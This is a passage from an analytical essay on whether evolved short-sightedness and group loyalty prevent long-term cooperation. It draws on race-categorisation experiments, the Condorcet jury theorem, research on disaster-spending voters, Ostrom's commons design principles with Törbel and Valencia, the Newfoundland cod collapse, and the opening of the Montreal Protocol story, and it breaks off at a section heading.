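It is unclear how far this extends to longstanding divisions. Sng and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which trivial groups produced a difference mainly in one part of the brain, while ethnic, national and political groups affected many more areas. Another found no such bias among minorities. That is some evidence against an inborn fear of unfamiliar races, but minorities see majority faces every day, so those faces may not be unfamiliar to them. The studies are small, with a median of about 20 participants, and Sng and colleagues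 used a lenient statistical threshold that could have allowed false positives.

### Keeping track of alliances

Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed in *Can race be erased?* (2001) that people notice race because it helps them guess who is allied with whom. Our ancestors needed to know who would take whose side in a fight. But they travelled on foot and would seldom have met anyone of another race, so natural selection had little chance to produce a mechanism for noticing race itself.

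To test this, the researchers showed participants photographs of players from two racially mixed basketball teams. Each photograph was paired with a remark from an argument between the teams. The researchers then unexpectedly asked who had said what. Participants' mistakes showed how they had sorted the speakers. Someone who often confuses two black players with each other, but seldom confuses a black player with a white one, has sorted them by race.

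When only the remarks showed who was on which team, participants sorted people mostly by race. When the teams also wore different-coloured shirts, participants sorted mostly by team, and sorting by race fell sharply after less than four minutes of watching. Similar cues did little to reduce sorting by sex, so the shirts had not simply distracted participants from everything else.

David Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby found the same pattern in 2014 with groups that cooperated peacefully and had no common enemy. In 2015, Pietraszewski and other colleagues found that people also sorted others by race less when political party predicted allegiances and race did not. In 2020, Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues combined five American studies and again found the effect, although it was small on average.

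These experiments measure memory, and a person can forget someone's race and still discriminate later. The effect may also disappear once participants return to a society in which race predicts where people live and how they vote. Kurzban and colleagues expected this, since they argued that racial categories last only while they match real alliances. A lasting change would therefore require new alliances outside the laboratory.

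Experience can also weaken loyalty to an existing group. In *Learning reduces ingroup bias more with perceived losses than gains across cultures*, Western participants became less biased towards insiders after insiders cost them money, and so did East Asians who identified weakly with their group. The readiness to form groups may itself be partly learned. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, artificial agents that began with no social knowledge developed a group bias, which was stronger when individuals were harder to tell apart. Favouritism can therefore arise without an inherited instinct for it, although this doesn't show that humans lack one.

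### Neighbours who seldom fight

Group loyalty does not usually seem to lead neighbouring ethnic groups to fight. In 1996, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin examined records from Africa in the 1960s and 1970s. They found that in an average year, about five in every 10,000 neighbouring pairs of groups had a recorded violent conflict.

They suggested two explanations. In the first, everyone expects a single crime to set off indiscriminate revenge, so people on both sides behave carefully. In the second, each group punishes its own members for harming outsiders, and the victim's group leaves the punishment to the offender's group. The second arrangement works because people usually know far more about troublemakers in their own group than outsiders do. It uses loyalty and local gossip to keep the peace, even if the groups don't like each other.

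Even at this rate, a country with 100 pairs of neighbouring groups would have an outbreak about once every 20 years, and historical records miss many smaller clashes. Peace that rests on fear of revenge can also collapse suddenly, as one incident draws in more and more people. A low average is less reassuring when a single failure can be as catastrophic as the 1994 genocide in Rwanda.

Foraging societies offer evidence from conditions closer to those in which human psychology evolved. Migliano and Vinicius cite a study of 32 such societies in which most people in a camp were unrelated, and people moved between camps so often that they might meet hundreds or thousands of people in a lifetime. They also cite signs of long-distance trade more than 180,000 years ago. Richerson describes how Shoshone families in the Great Basin of North America gathered in winter camps that welcomed anyone who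 spoke Shoshone or the language of an allied tribe, including strangers.

Contact between groups may have been violent, however. Stone found far from its source may have been taken in a raid, and genes can spread through the capture of women. Recent foragers may also be a poor guide to ancient ones, since many now live under governments that suppress fighting. Richerson's other example is the Turkana of Kenya, herders who join cattle raids with hundreds of men they may not know, even though about 2% of the raiders die each time. People's willingness to trust strangers who speak their dialect can help them attack their neighbours as well as share a camp.

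Douglas Fry and colleagues (2021) studied what they call peace systems, clusters of neighbouring societies that do not make war on each other. Their examples include the tribes of the Upper Xingu in Brazil, the Iroquois Confederacy and the European Union. They compared 16 peace systems with 30 other societies and found that the member societies of peace systems shared more of a common identity, had more ties and depended more on one another. Norms, values and rituals that discouraged war best distinguished the peace systems from the other societies.

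Since Fry and colleagues chose these cases because they were peaceful, the comparison can't show whether shared rituals caused the peace or grew out of it. Outside threats may also have helped keep the peace. The Iroquois nations stopped fighting one another but fought long wars against their neighbours, and the European Union developed under American military protection during the Cold War. Still, France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and now share a parliament and a currency, and their citizens' genes can't plausibly have changed enough to explain this.

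### Where the boundary falls

The tendency to divide people into "us" and "them" looks nearly universal. It appears in young children, in every country that Romano's and Rahal's teams tested, and in groups formed by a coin toss minutes earlier. But who counts as "us" is much less fixed. People can belong to a family, a profession and a country at once, and circumstances affect which of these they are thinking about. Richerson and Boyd's symbolic work-arounds depend on this flexibility, because a flag or a uniform would be useless if people could be loyal only to those they knew.

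Extending group loyalty to all of humanity is harder because, as Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues pointed out, humanity has no outsiders to unite against. The experiments with peaceful groups suggest that a shared project may partly replace a shared enemy in uniting people, but they involved a few people in a laboratory, not governments with armies. They also don't solve Waring's population structure problem, which is that humanity has no other planets to learn from.

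Rival countries can limit a technology without becoming one group. Ill will makes this harder and seems to follow real disputes. In the Cologne study, participants were least likely to share generously with people from the United States and China, and the pattern of sharing between countries matched both their votes at the United Nations and their military conflicts. Vanessa Clemens, one of the researchers, argues that such attitudes can limit what political leaders are able to agree on. Leaders who gain from a quarrel may also shape these attitudes by teaching their citizens whom to distrust.

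## Do governments inherit the short horizons of voters and officials?

Experiments on individuals can show that people prefer early rewards and favour their own group. But parliaments and ministries make laws, and a group can decide better or worse than its members would alone. The mismatch argument therefore also needs to show that short-sighted people produce short-sighted governments. Savulescu and Persson argue for this using a theorem about voting that defenders of democracy usually cite.

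### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, vote between two options, that one option is right, and that each person independently picks it with probability p. The chance that the majority picks it is

P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is above one half, P approaches 1 as n grows. If p is below one half, P approaches 0.

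If 10,001 voters are each right 51% of the time, about 5,101 of them will be right on average, and a majority needs 5,001. The standard deviation is about 50, so the majority is wrong only if the count falls at least two standard deviations below average, and it is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right 49% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. With 101 voters, the figures are 58% and 42%. A very slight lean among individual voters therefore makes the result nearly certain when the electorate is large.

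According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, these theorems form the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy, which hold that many people voting together tend to decide well. Savulescu and Persson argue that, by the same reasoning, a wrong majority is almost certain if evolved biases make voters slightly more often wrong than right about climate policy.

The mathematics is correct, but the bias has to push average accuracy below one half. Suppose 40% of voters are so short-sighted that they choose correctly only 30% of the time, while the other 60% choose correctly 65% of the time. Average accuracy is then 51%, and the majority in a large electorate will still nearly always choose correctly. The result of a vote also doesn't show whether average accuracy was above or below one half. If 60% vote for a policy, the voters' average accuracy was probably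 about 60% if the policy was right and about 40% if it was wrong.

The votes must also be independent, and people who read the same newspapers and follow the same parties don't vote independently. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) showed that a large electorate can still reach the right answer with a suitable voting rule, provided the average correlation between voters becomes small as their number grows. Otherwise, adding voters eventually stops improving accuracy. With an average correlation of 0.01, millions of voters are about as reliable as 100 independent ones. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority would then be right about 58% of the time. If each is right 49% of the time, it would be right about 42% of the time.

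This weakens Savulescu and Persson's "almost certain" as much as it weakens the optimists' version. They need a bias that everyone has to the same degree on every occasion, because that would lower p and leave the votes independent. But if news and campaigns can strengthen or weaken the bias, voters will tend to be wrong together on some occasions and right together on others. The evidence that patience varies with circumstances makes this kind of bias more likely.

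Finally, the theorem describes a direct vote on a policy, which is rare outside referendums. Most voters choose between candidates who each stand for dozens of policies, and they often don't know what those candidates did in office.

### What voters reward

Disasters are a good test of whether voters punish foresight, because governments can spend money before or after they happen. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential election results in more than 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes.

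Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages for the projects that governments chose to fund, and additional projects would probably save less. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

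Healy and Malhotra didn't find steep temporal discounting in their tests, although they call voters myopic. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over the previous three years. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Impatience can't explain that difference, because cleared roads are an immediate benefit too. Voters seem to have rewarded money they received personally. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra couldn't tell whether voters would also have rewarded preparedness money paid to them directly.

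Other researchers argue that voters do care about prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. When asked whether the government should put disaster prevention or relief first, 69% chose prevention and 20% relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Participants then rated hypothetical governors who had or hadn't raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. A second survey in 2023, after the pandemic had faded from the news, again found a strong preference for prevention.

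People can support spending in a survey without having to pay for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted solely to disaster prevention before voters in general elections, and 82% passed, compared with about 75% of all such referendums. One was a 2006 Californian plan to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. It won 64% of the vote statewide and 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect. Eleven measures are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, and legislatures may have picked favourable moments. The Californian vote came a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. But these referendums are the cases closest to the jury theorem's direct vote, and in most of them voters agreed to pay for prevention before a disaster.

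Both sets of findings can be right. The people in the survey knew what each governor had done, whereas few voters hear about a levee that holds. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicize their work on prevention, so voters get little chance to reward it. An incumbent deciding how to spend next year's budget still faces the incentives that Healy and Malhotra measured, whatever voters would prefer if they were better informed.

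Attention can also fade. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra take this as a sign that even Katrina made people care about preparedness only for a while. Some of the drop probably comes from the change from two choices to one, and some perhaps from repairs already under way.

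### Impatience or distrust

Voters who doubt that a government will deliver can look impatient even if they aren't. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard measures of patience mix attitudes to time with attitudes to risk.

Suppose a perfectly patient voter thinks there is a 5% chance each year that politicians will raid a fund set aside for a later benefit. By that estimate, the fund has a 77% chance of lasting 5 years but only a 13% chance of lasting 40. The voter will reject a 40-year plan, just as an impatient voter would. If the yearly risk were 1%, the fund would have a 67% chance of lasting 40 years, and the voter might well support the plan.

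Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, tried to separate impatience from distrust in an experiment with 1,067 Americans. Participants read about a plan to raise taxes and trim benefits slightly in Social Security, the federal pension scheme, to avoid larger tax rises and cuts later. The researchers randomly varied whether participants read that these larger changes would otherwise come in 5, 10 or 40 years. On a scale from 0 to 1, support was about 0.10 lower with a 40-year delay than with a 5-year delay, roughly the same as the gap between people with and without a college degree. Most participants opposed the plan even with the 5-year delay.

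The effect depended on trust. Among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, willingness to pay fell by 18 points out of 100 as the benefits moved from 5 to 40 years away. Among those who trusted it more with money, the delay made no detectable difference. If impatience alone were the cause, support should have fallen in both groups.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Jacobs and Matthews asked three questions about trust, and only the one about waste produced the pattern, most clearly among participants who had read nothing about the plan's chances of success. They also couldn't assign trust at random, and people who distrust the government may differ in other ways. In the 2008 paper, reassuring people that the plan would work didn't significantly reduce the effect of delay, but *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews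 2013) reports that it did. Their journal article *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012) also reports significant discounting of delayed benefits. In a more recent survey experiment by other researchers, people only slightly preferred policies that delivered benefits sooner, and political trust made no difference to that preference.

*Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) reports three further experiments that provide more convincing evidence. In one, all participants considered a small rise in petrol tax to repair roads and bridges, but the researchers varied who would manage the work. Support was one-third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers were in charge than when Congress was (Jacobs and Matthews, *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods*, 2015). Among conservatives, support was twice as high with local governments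 in charge as with Congress. The tax and the roads were the same in each case, so neither impatience nor dislike of tax can explain the difference.

The other two experiments tested budget rules. People were more willing to pay for investments, from environmental protection to border control, when the money would go into a fund reserved for that purpose. Giving the decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure them. Independent agencies may still make better long-term decisions, but a government can't assume voters will support a sacrifice because experts will manage it.

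### Are politicians more far-sighted?

Officials might correct for voters' short horizons if they were more patient or reasoned better. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) gave sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decisions as ordinary citizens, and concluded that the politicians were at least as prone to common errors of judgment.

Politicians and citizens differed most clearly on sunk costs, which cannot be recovered and so should not affect later decisions. In a hypothetical case, a government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses and got back less than it expected. Officials now wanted another $100 million. Of 382 politicians, 84% voted to continue, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to keep funding a program because money has already been spent on it. But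 the officials forecast that the government would recover both the new money and the original shortfall, which gave anyone who believed them a good reason to continue. Politicians were also no keener to continue when the earlier loss was larger, so the gap may partly reflect greater trust in official forecasts.

Politicians were no better than citizens at ignoring the way a choice was worded. In a problem about a disease outbreak, 41% of politicians chose the riskier response when the outcomes were described as gains, and 80% when the same outcomes were described as losses, compared with 36% and 71% of citizens. Politicians also stuck more often to policies presented as the status quo, which could delay new rules when technology changes quickly.

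Politicians and citizens hardly differed in patience. The researchers measured how large a future public investment had to be before someone would wait two years for it, so a lower figure means more patience. The study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* reports an average of 14.31 for politicians and 14.63 for citizens. In Belgium the two groups had the same average. Politicians were a little more patient than citizens in Canada and a little less patient in Israel. Politicians averaged 14.00 without any mention of an election during the wait and 14.65 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

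In Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), Lior Sheffer and Peter Loewen write that politicians discount the future at least as steeply as citizens, especially when an election falls during the wait. The experiment's averages don't clearly support either part of that claim. But the election in the experiment was imaginary, so the results can't show how politicians behave when their own jobs are at risk.

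Differences between individual officials may matter more than the average. Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2014) measured patience and strategic skill in 92 American policy elites and 509 university students, then asked them about international trade agreements. More patient people were more likely to prefer treaties with many members and larger long-term benefits. This is some evidence that psychology has an independent effect, although the patient participants may have differed in other ways too. Enforcement also made people more willing to ratify an agreement, and the ability to anticipate other players' moves had about twice as large an effect. Patience is therefore only one of several influences on support for a treaty, and a government can change the enforcement terms much more easily than it can change the negotiator.

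### Bodies that speak for future generations

Some parliaments have tried to lengthen their horizons by giving someone the job of thinking about the future. Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament who study long-term issues and respond to a report on the future that the government submits once each parliamentary term. The committee can inform legislators, but it cannot block a bill, and its influence on particular laws is hard to trace.

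Wales went further with the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to take account of the long-term effects of their decisions. The Act also created an independent commissioner who can review their work and make recommendations. The bodies must respond publicly but can reject a recommendation if they explain why. In 2019 the Welsh government dropped plans for a motorway near Newport, which the commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. But the First Minister also gave the cost as a reason, so it isn't clear that Howe's opposition was decisive. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales concluded that the Act was not driving the system-wide change it was meant to bring about.

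Stronger powers can make such a body less secure. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations, whose head could ask for time to examine a bill before legislators voted on it. Some legislators came to see this as interference, and parliament did not appoint a successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary created a separate commissioner for future generations in 2008 but merged the office into its general ombudsman's office from 2012. These few cases can't establish a rule, but they illustrate how hard it is to protect such a body when today's legislators can abolish it and the future generations it represents can't vote.

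### When bias gets through

Institutions transmit individual bias most directly when people vote on a policy themselves and most of them lean the same way. They can also produce short-sighted policy from far-sighted people. Consider a president who cares deeply about the next century and wants to stay in office to protect it. If relief payments win votes and flood defences don't, the president has the same reason to favour relief as a rival who cares only about winning. The election then amplifies short-termism, because the policy is more short-sighted than the president and many of the voters are. Better public information about prevention could weaken this effect even if nobody became more patient.

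An institution can filter out a bias only if someone in the process has different information or incentives, and enough power to change the result. Adding people with the same bias doesn't help. The jury theorem implies that if a committee's members each tend to be wrong, a larger committee is even more likely to reach the wrong decision. Sheffer and colleagues' results also give little reason to expect politicians to be more patient than the people who elect them. A reserved fund is more promising because it makes it harder for the next government to divert the money, however impatient its ministers are. But it works only as long as repealing the rule that protects the fund is more trouble than obeying it.

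## Commons that communities have managed for centuries

For hundreds of years, some farming villages have kept rules that protect their commons for the future, although villagers could have voted to change them. Commons are resources that many people share, such as pastures, forests and rivers. According to a famous argument, these villages should have ruined their land long ago.

### Hardin's prediction and Ostrom's answer

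The American ecologist Garrett Hardin, in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the profit but bears only part of the damage to the grass. Suppose twenty herdsmen share the pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $200 of damage, split equally among them. The owner's share of the damage is only $10, so he adds the cow. If all twenty do the same, each gains $100 and loses $200. Hardin proposed either private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and fines that most of the people affected accept.

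The tragedy of the commons is mainly a collective action problem, but Hardin also made a claim about evolution. He wrote that natural selection favours people who can deny the truth, because denial benefits them even while their society suffers. He thought education could counteract this tendency, but that every generation would have to be taught again.

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, replied that Hardin's model works where users don't communicate, don't trust each other and can't change the rules, but describes other commons badly. Ostrom gathered cases in which users had met, written their own rules and enforced them. The youngest arrangement was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. Hardin later narrowed his claim, writing in an encyclopedia entry on Econlib that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin.

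### Grazing rights in Törbel

The Swiss mountain village of Törbel, with about 600 people, has a pasture much like the one Hardin imagined. In *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common* (1976), the American anthropologist Robert Netting traced the pasture's rules through the village archive. In 1483, 22 residents formed an association to regulate the high summer pasture, the forest and the waste land. An outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to use any of these, and the members decided whether to admit newcomers.

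A rule of 1517 barred members from sending more cows up to graze in summer than they could feed through the winter, so the hay from a family's own meadows limited its use of the common grass. Anyone who exceeded the limit paid a heavy fine. Ostrom adds that the official who imposed the fines kept half the money, which gave him a reason to look for cheats. They were also easy to catch, because someone had to count the cows as soon as they arrived to work out each family's share of the cheese, which herdsmen made from all the milk together.

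Cattle owners walked up on Sundays to look at their animals, and poor grazing soon showed in lower milk yields. They met every year to discuss the rules and elect officials, and a code of 1531 included procedures for settling disputes. Netting found the winter-feed rule still in force more than 450 years after the villagers adopted it.

The villagers chose common ownership deliberately. They owned their meadows, gardens and grain fields privately, and for centuries they bought, sold and mortgaged them. Netting found that they kept land in common where it yielded little, where the location of the best grass varied and where fencing would have cost too much. He concluded that they had avoided Hardin's tragedy through a democratic decision based on a sound understanding of what overgrazing would do.

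Törbel is evidence against the impossibility reading, because its people grazed less to protect grass for later, under a rule that stayed in force long after those who wrote it had died. The pasture is only a moderate test of patience, since damage shows up within a season. The forest is a harder test because much of it is slow-growing larch. The village restricted cutting to what would grow back, although many of those who held back would never have used the trees they spared. Neither case tests impartiality towards outsiders, because the village excluded them.

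### Eight design principles

The rules differed greatly from place to place, so Ostrom looked for features that the long-lasting arrangements shared. She found eight, each of which deals with a different threat to cooperation:

1. The rules make clear who may use the resource and where it ends. Otherwise strangers can take whatever the members save.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more. A rule that works on one river may waste water on the next, and people resent paying for their neighbours' gains.
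3. Most users can take part in changing the rules. They are the first to notice when a rule no longer works.
4. The people who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them. Promising to obey is easy, but someone has to notice when a member gives in to temptation.
5. Penalties start low and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. A crushing fine for one lapse can turn a cooperative member into an enemy, while leniency towards habitual cheats makes everyone else feel foolish.
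6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Even "send one person to clean the canal" leaves room for argument about whether a child counts.
7. The government lets users make their own rules. If it doesn't, anyone who dislikes a local rule can ask officials to overturn it.
8. In large systems, smaller groups sit within bigger ones. Farmers on a side channel have different problems from those who share the main canal, and rules at one level can't solve both.

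The irrigation system around Valencia, Spain, shows several of these working together. When water is scarce, farmers along a canal open their gates in a fixed order. Each may take what he needs but must not waste any, and anyone who isn't ready misses his turn. The next farmer is therefore usually nearby, watching for his neighbour to finish, which cuts the detection lag to almost nothing without extra work. Hired guards also patrol the canals, under an elected head who must farm land there.

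The heads of seven canals meet as a court every Thursday morning outside Valencia's cathedral. They question the parties in public, without lawyers, and decide at once. The head of the canal involved in a dispute takes no part in the decision.

Records of fines from Castellón, a nearby irrigation district, indicate how well such systems worked. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 farmers there had 25 chances each to steal water in a year, or 25,000 in all. The books for 1443 and 1486 list roughly 200 thefts a year, a rate of 0.8%. If the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate was still only about 3%. Theft was this rare even though most fines came to a few pennies and stolen water could save a whole season's crop.

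### Instincts that help and instincts that need restraint

A farmer who weighed only the fine against the crop would have stolen the water. Ostrom argues that people keep to a rule as long as they see most others doing so. Guards reassure honest farmers as well as deterring thieves, and a small fine works because the neighbours hear about it. Such enforcement relies on people's concern for their reputation, sense of fairness and willingness to punish cheats. In some Japanese villages, patrolling the common land was among the most prestigious jobs a young man could have, and the patrols could demand sake from anyone they caught.

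Richerson and Henrich (2012), in *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions*, argue that people evolved to learn the norms of those around them and often come to value obeying them for their own sake. They suggest that this may help people resist immediate rewards. If so, one evolved tendency could partly make up for another. But they point out that reputation and punishment can sustain any custom, including one that harms the whole group.

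Other features restrain evolved tendencies. Medieval Valencian farmers were ready to fight at once over water, and a weekly court gave them an alternative to revenge. Graduated penalties keep angry members from punishing a cheat too harshly. The head of the canal involved in a dispute cannot judge the case, which keeps his loyalty to his own members from affecting the verdict. The boundaries, by contrast, make use of group loyalty, and they can be unjust. In parts of Switzerland, poorer residents without full membership had little or no access to the commons.

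Even perfectly patient farmers would need fixed irrigation turns and guards if they put their own crops first. Evolved psychology probably matters more for details such as small fines for first offences and public hearings. These details give some support to the view that institutions can be designed around evolved limits, although a cool-headed farmer who expected to deal with the same neighbours for life would also guard his reputation.

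The cases also suggest that institutions affect how far ahead people plan. Ostrom says these farmers discounted the future only a little, because they expected their grandchildren to inherit the land. Secure membership makes waiting worthwhile, much as a kept promise did for the children in Kidd's marshmallow experiment.

### How well the principles hold up

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás scored 91 later studies from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Nine mostly theoretical papers averaged only 2.33, so the strongest criticism came more from argument than from fieldwork.

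They also coded 77 individual cases, splitting three of the principles in two. A case fits a principle if management succeeded where the feature was present or failed where it was absent.

| Feature | Cases that fit | Cases that don't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 | 11.7 |
| Contributions match benefits | 20 | 2 | 10.0 |
| Clear membership | 53 | 10 | 5.3 |
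| Rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Monitors exist | 50 | 13 | 3.8 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Users help change the rules | 36 | 13 | 2.8 |
| Graduated penalties | 25 | 11 | 2.3 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 29 | 13 | 2.2 |
| Government accepts local rules | 35 | 16 | 2.2 |
| Smaller groups within bigger ones | 34 | 17 | 2.0 |

The last feature in the table had the weakest link with success, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was present in 27 of 31 successes but also in 13 of 20 failures, so it may help without being enough. Whether monitors answer to the users seems to matter more than whether there are any monitors. Having monitors at all was fairly common even among failures, at 10 of 28, but only one of nine failures had monitors who answered to the users.

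These figures have some large gaps because Cox and colleagues left a feature blank when a study didn't describe it clearly, so each row rests on a different set of cases. Researchers who knew Ostrom's theory might also have looked harder for its features in successful communities, but studies that never mentioned the principles supported them just as well. A commons in poor condition can also lead a community to adopt a feature. One analysis of 95 Indian community forests found worse conditions where there were guards, apparently because villagers hired them once a forest was in trouble.

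In 2016, Jacopo Baggio and colleagues studied combinations of principles in 69 irrigation, fishing and forestry cases. Rules that suited local conditions and contributions that matched benefits were important in all three types of case. Clear membership mattered most when the resource moved, as fish do, and monitoring mattered most when it stayed in place. The principles are therefore better used as a list of problems to solve than as a fixed set of instructions.

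### Survivors, failures and cod

Ostrom chose her oldest cases because they had lasted, and derived the principles from what they had in common. That method can't show how often such arrangements succeed or what success usually takes, which would require a representative sample. If a hundred villages had adopted Törbel's rules and ninety had ruined their pastures anyway, a study of the other ten would look just as encouraging. Ostrom acknowledged this limit, writing that her cases demonstrate "the feasibility (but obviously not the likelihood)" of lasting self-government.

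Ostrom therefore compared the survivors with failures, including overcrowded Turkish fisheries and an irrigation project in Sri Lanka. None of the failures clearly had more than three of the eight features. The most informative comparison is between three groundwater basins near Los Angeles before and after their users changed the rules. Landowners and water companies had been racing to pump water, which risked drawing seawater into the wells. They negotiated limits on pumping and set up bodies to manage the basins, increasing the number of features present from two to all eight. The new arrangements had lasted 30 to 40 years when Ostrom wrote, though the pumpers could also buy imported water, which made restraint easier. In California's Mojave Desert, users facing a similar problem failed to agree on workable rules.

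The cod fishery off Newfoundland was a far bigger failure. Foreign factory trawlers helped push the catch of northern cod above 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Canada took control of waters up to 200 miles from its coast in 1977, which put most of the stock under one government. But scientists overestimated how many fish were left, partly because trawlers could still find dense shoals as the total shrank. Inshore fishers warned during the 1980s that their catches were falling. In 1989 scientists advised a limit of 125,000 tonnes, but the government set it at 235,000. It closed the fishery in 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work, and lifted the ban only in 2024.

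Ostrom had criticised Canada's approach two years before the closure. Federal officials were imposing one set of rules on the whole east coast, often without consulting fishers or recognising the rules that harbours already had. Fishers took out licences they didn't need because they feared they couldn't get them later. The number of registered fishers in Newfoundland more than doubled between 1974 and 1980, to about 35,000. Far fewer people fished. But better harbour rules could not have saved the cod from trawlers far out at sea.

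The cod collapse gives the mismatch argument some support, because ministers put jobs that year ahead of jobs later. But voters would object to losing their livelihoods even without evolved cognitive limits, and faulty estimates made high catches look safe. Nobody could see how many cod were left, so the fishery was harder to monitor than Törbel's pastures, where villagers could count their cows.

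### Larger and faster commons

Most of the successes are local. The largest in Ostrom's book involved about 15,000 users, all in one country. Many of the farmers expected to live beside the same neighbours for life, and they had time to make mistakes. Ostrom thought it almost impossible to get such rules right at the first attempt, or even after several. Swiss villages that require everyone to agree before changing a rule have been slower to adjust to rising labour costs.

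In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Burger and colleagues explain why oceans and the atmosphere are harder to manage than local commons. These resources have many more users, with less in common, and countries are usually bound only by rules they have accepted. Rapid change makes past experience less useful, and there is no second planet on which to try again, a difficulty that Waring's team later made central to its argument. Ostrom and colleagues still saw grounds for hope because the variety of existing institutions gives people more arrangements to learn from.

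*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* is more optimistic, arguing that villages and countries face the same underlying problem, so similar principles should help both. The comparison has some merit because governments, like farmers, want to know that others are keeping their side of a bargain, and countries are few enough to watch one another. But a country that cheats doesn't have to face its neighbours every day as a farmer does, and it can ignore a court more easily. Cox and colleagues thought several of the principles could plausibly work on a larger scale but had no evidence from large systems to test this.

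In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) concludes that many of the principles also apply to the risks of emerging technologies but need changes, including more investment in science, independent monitoring that answers to everyone affected, and plans for revising the institutions themselves. The changes are needed because a company that releases a dangerous product may keep the profit while strangers bear the harm, whereas a herdsman who ruins a pasture goes hungry along with his neighbours. Those strangers might not know they are at risk until it is too late to learn by trial and error.

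## The treaty that protected the ozone layer

For decades, people in Europe and North America who bought fridges and spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) raised the risk of skin cancer for people everywhere, including many not yet born, and nobody could see it happening. Governments still signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which shows that evolved short-sightedness and group loyalty do not make global agreements impossible. The treaty's parties have since phased out 99.5% of the substances that damage the ozone layer, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

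### From a hypothesis to a treaty

CFCs came into use around 1930 as a replacement for toxic or flammable refrigerants. They don't burn and hardly react with anything, so companies also used them in spray cans and insulating foam and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability made CFCs a threat to the ozone layer. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and emerges unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground.

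Although nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, American consumers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, as Cass Sunstein recounted in 2007, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. This was a mild test of foresight, since switching to a pump or a roll-on costs little, but people did respond to a harm they knew only from a chemical theory.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and sharing information but did not require them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this loss, which became known as the ozone hole.

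Governments accepted the Montreal Protocol's first limits based largely on a forecast of ozone loss, though public alarm about the ozone hole may well have helped. When 24 countries and the European Community signed the treaty on 16 September 1987, scientists had not established what caused the hole. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left it out of their discussions. Strong evidence that chlorine was responsible came about two weeks after the signing, from aircraft that had flown into the hole.

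### How the parties tightened the rules

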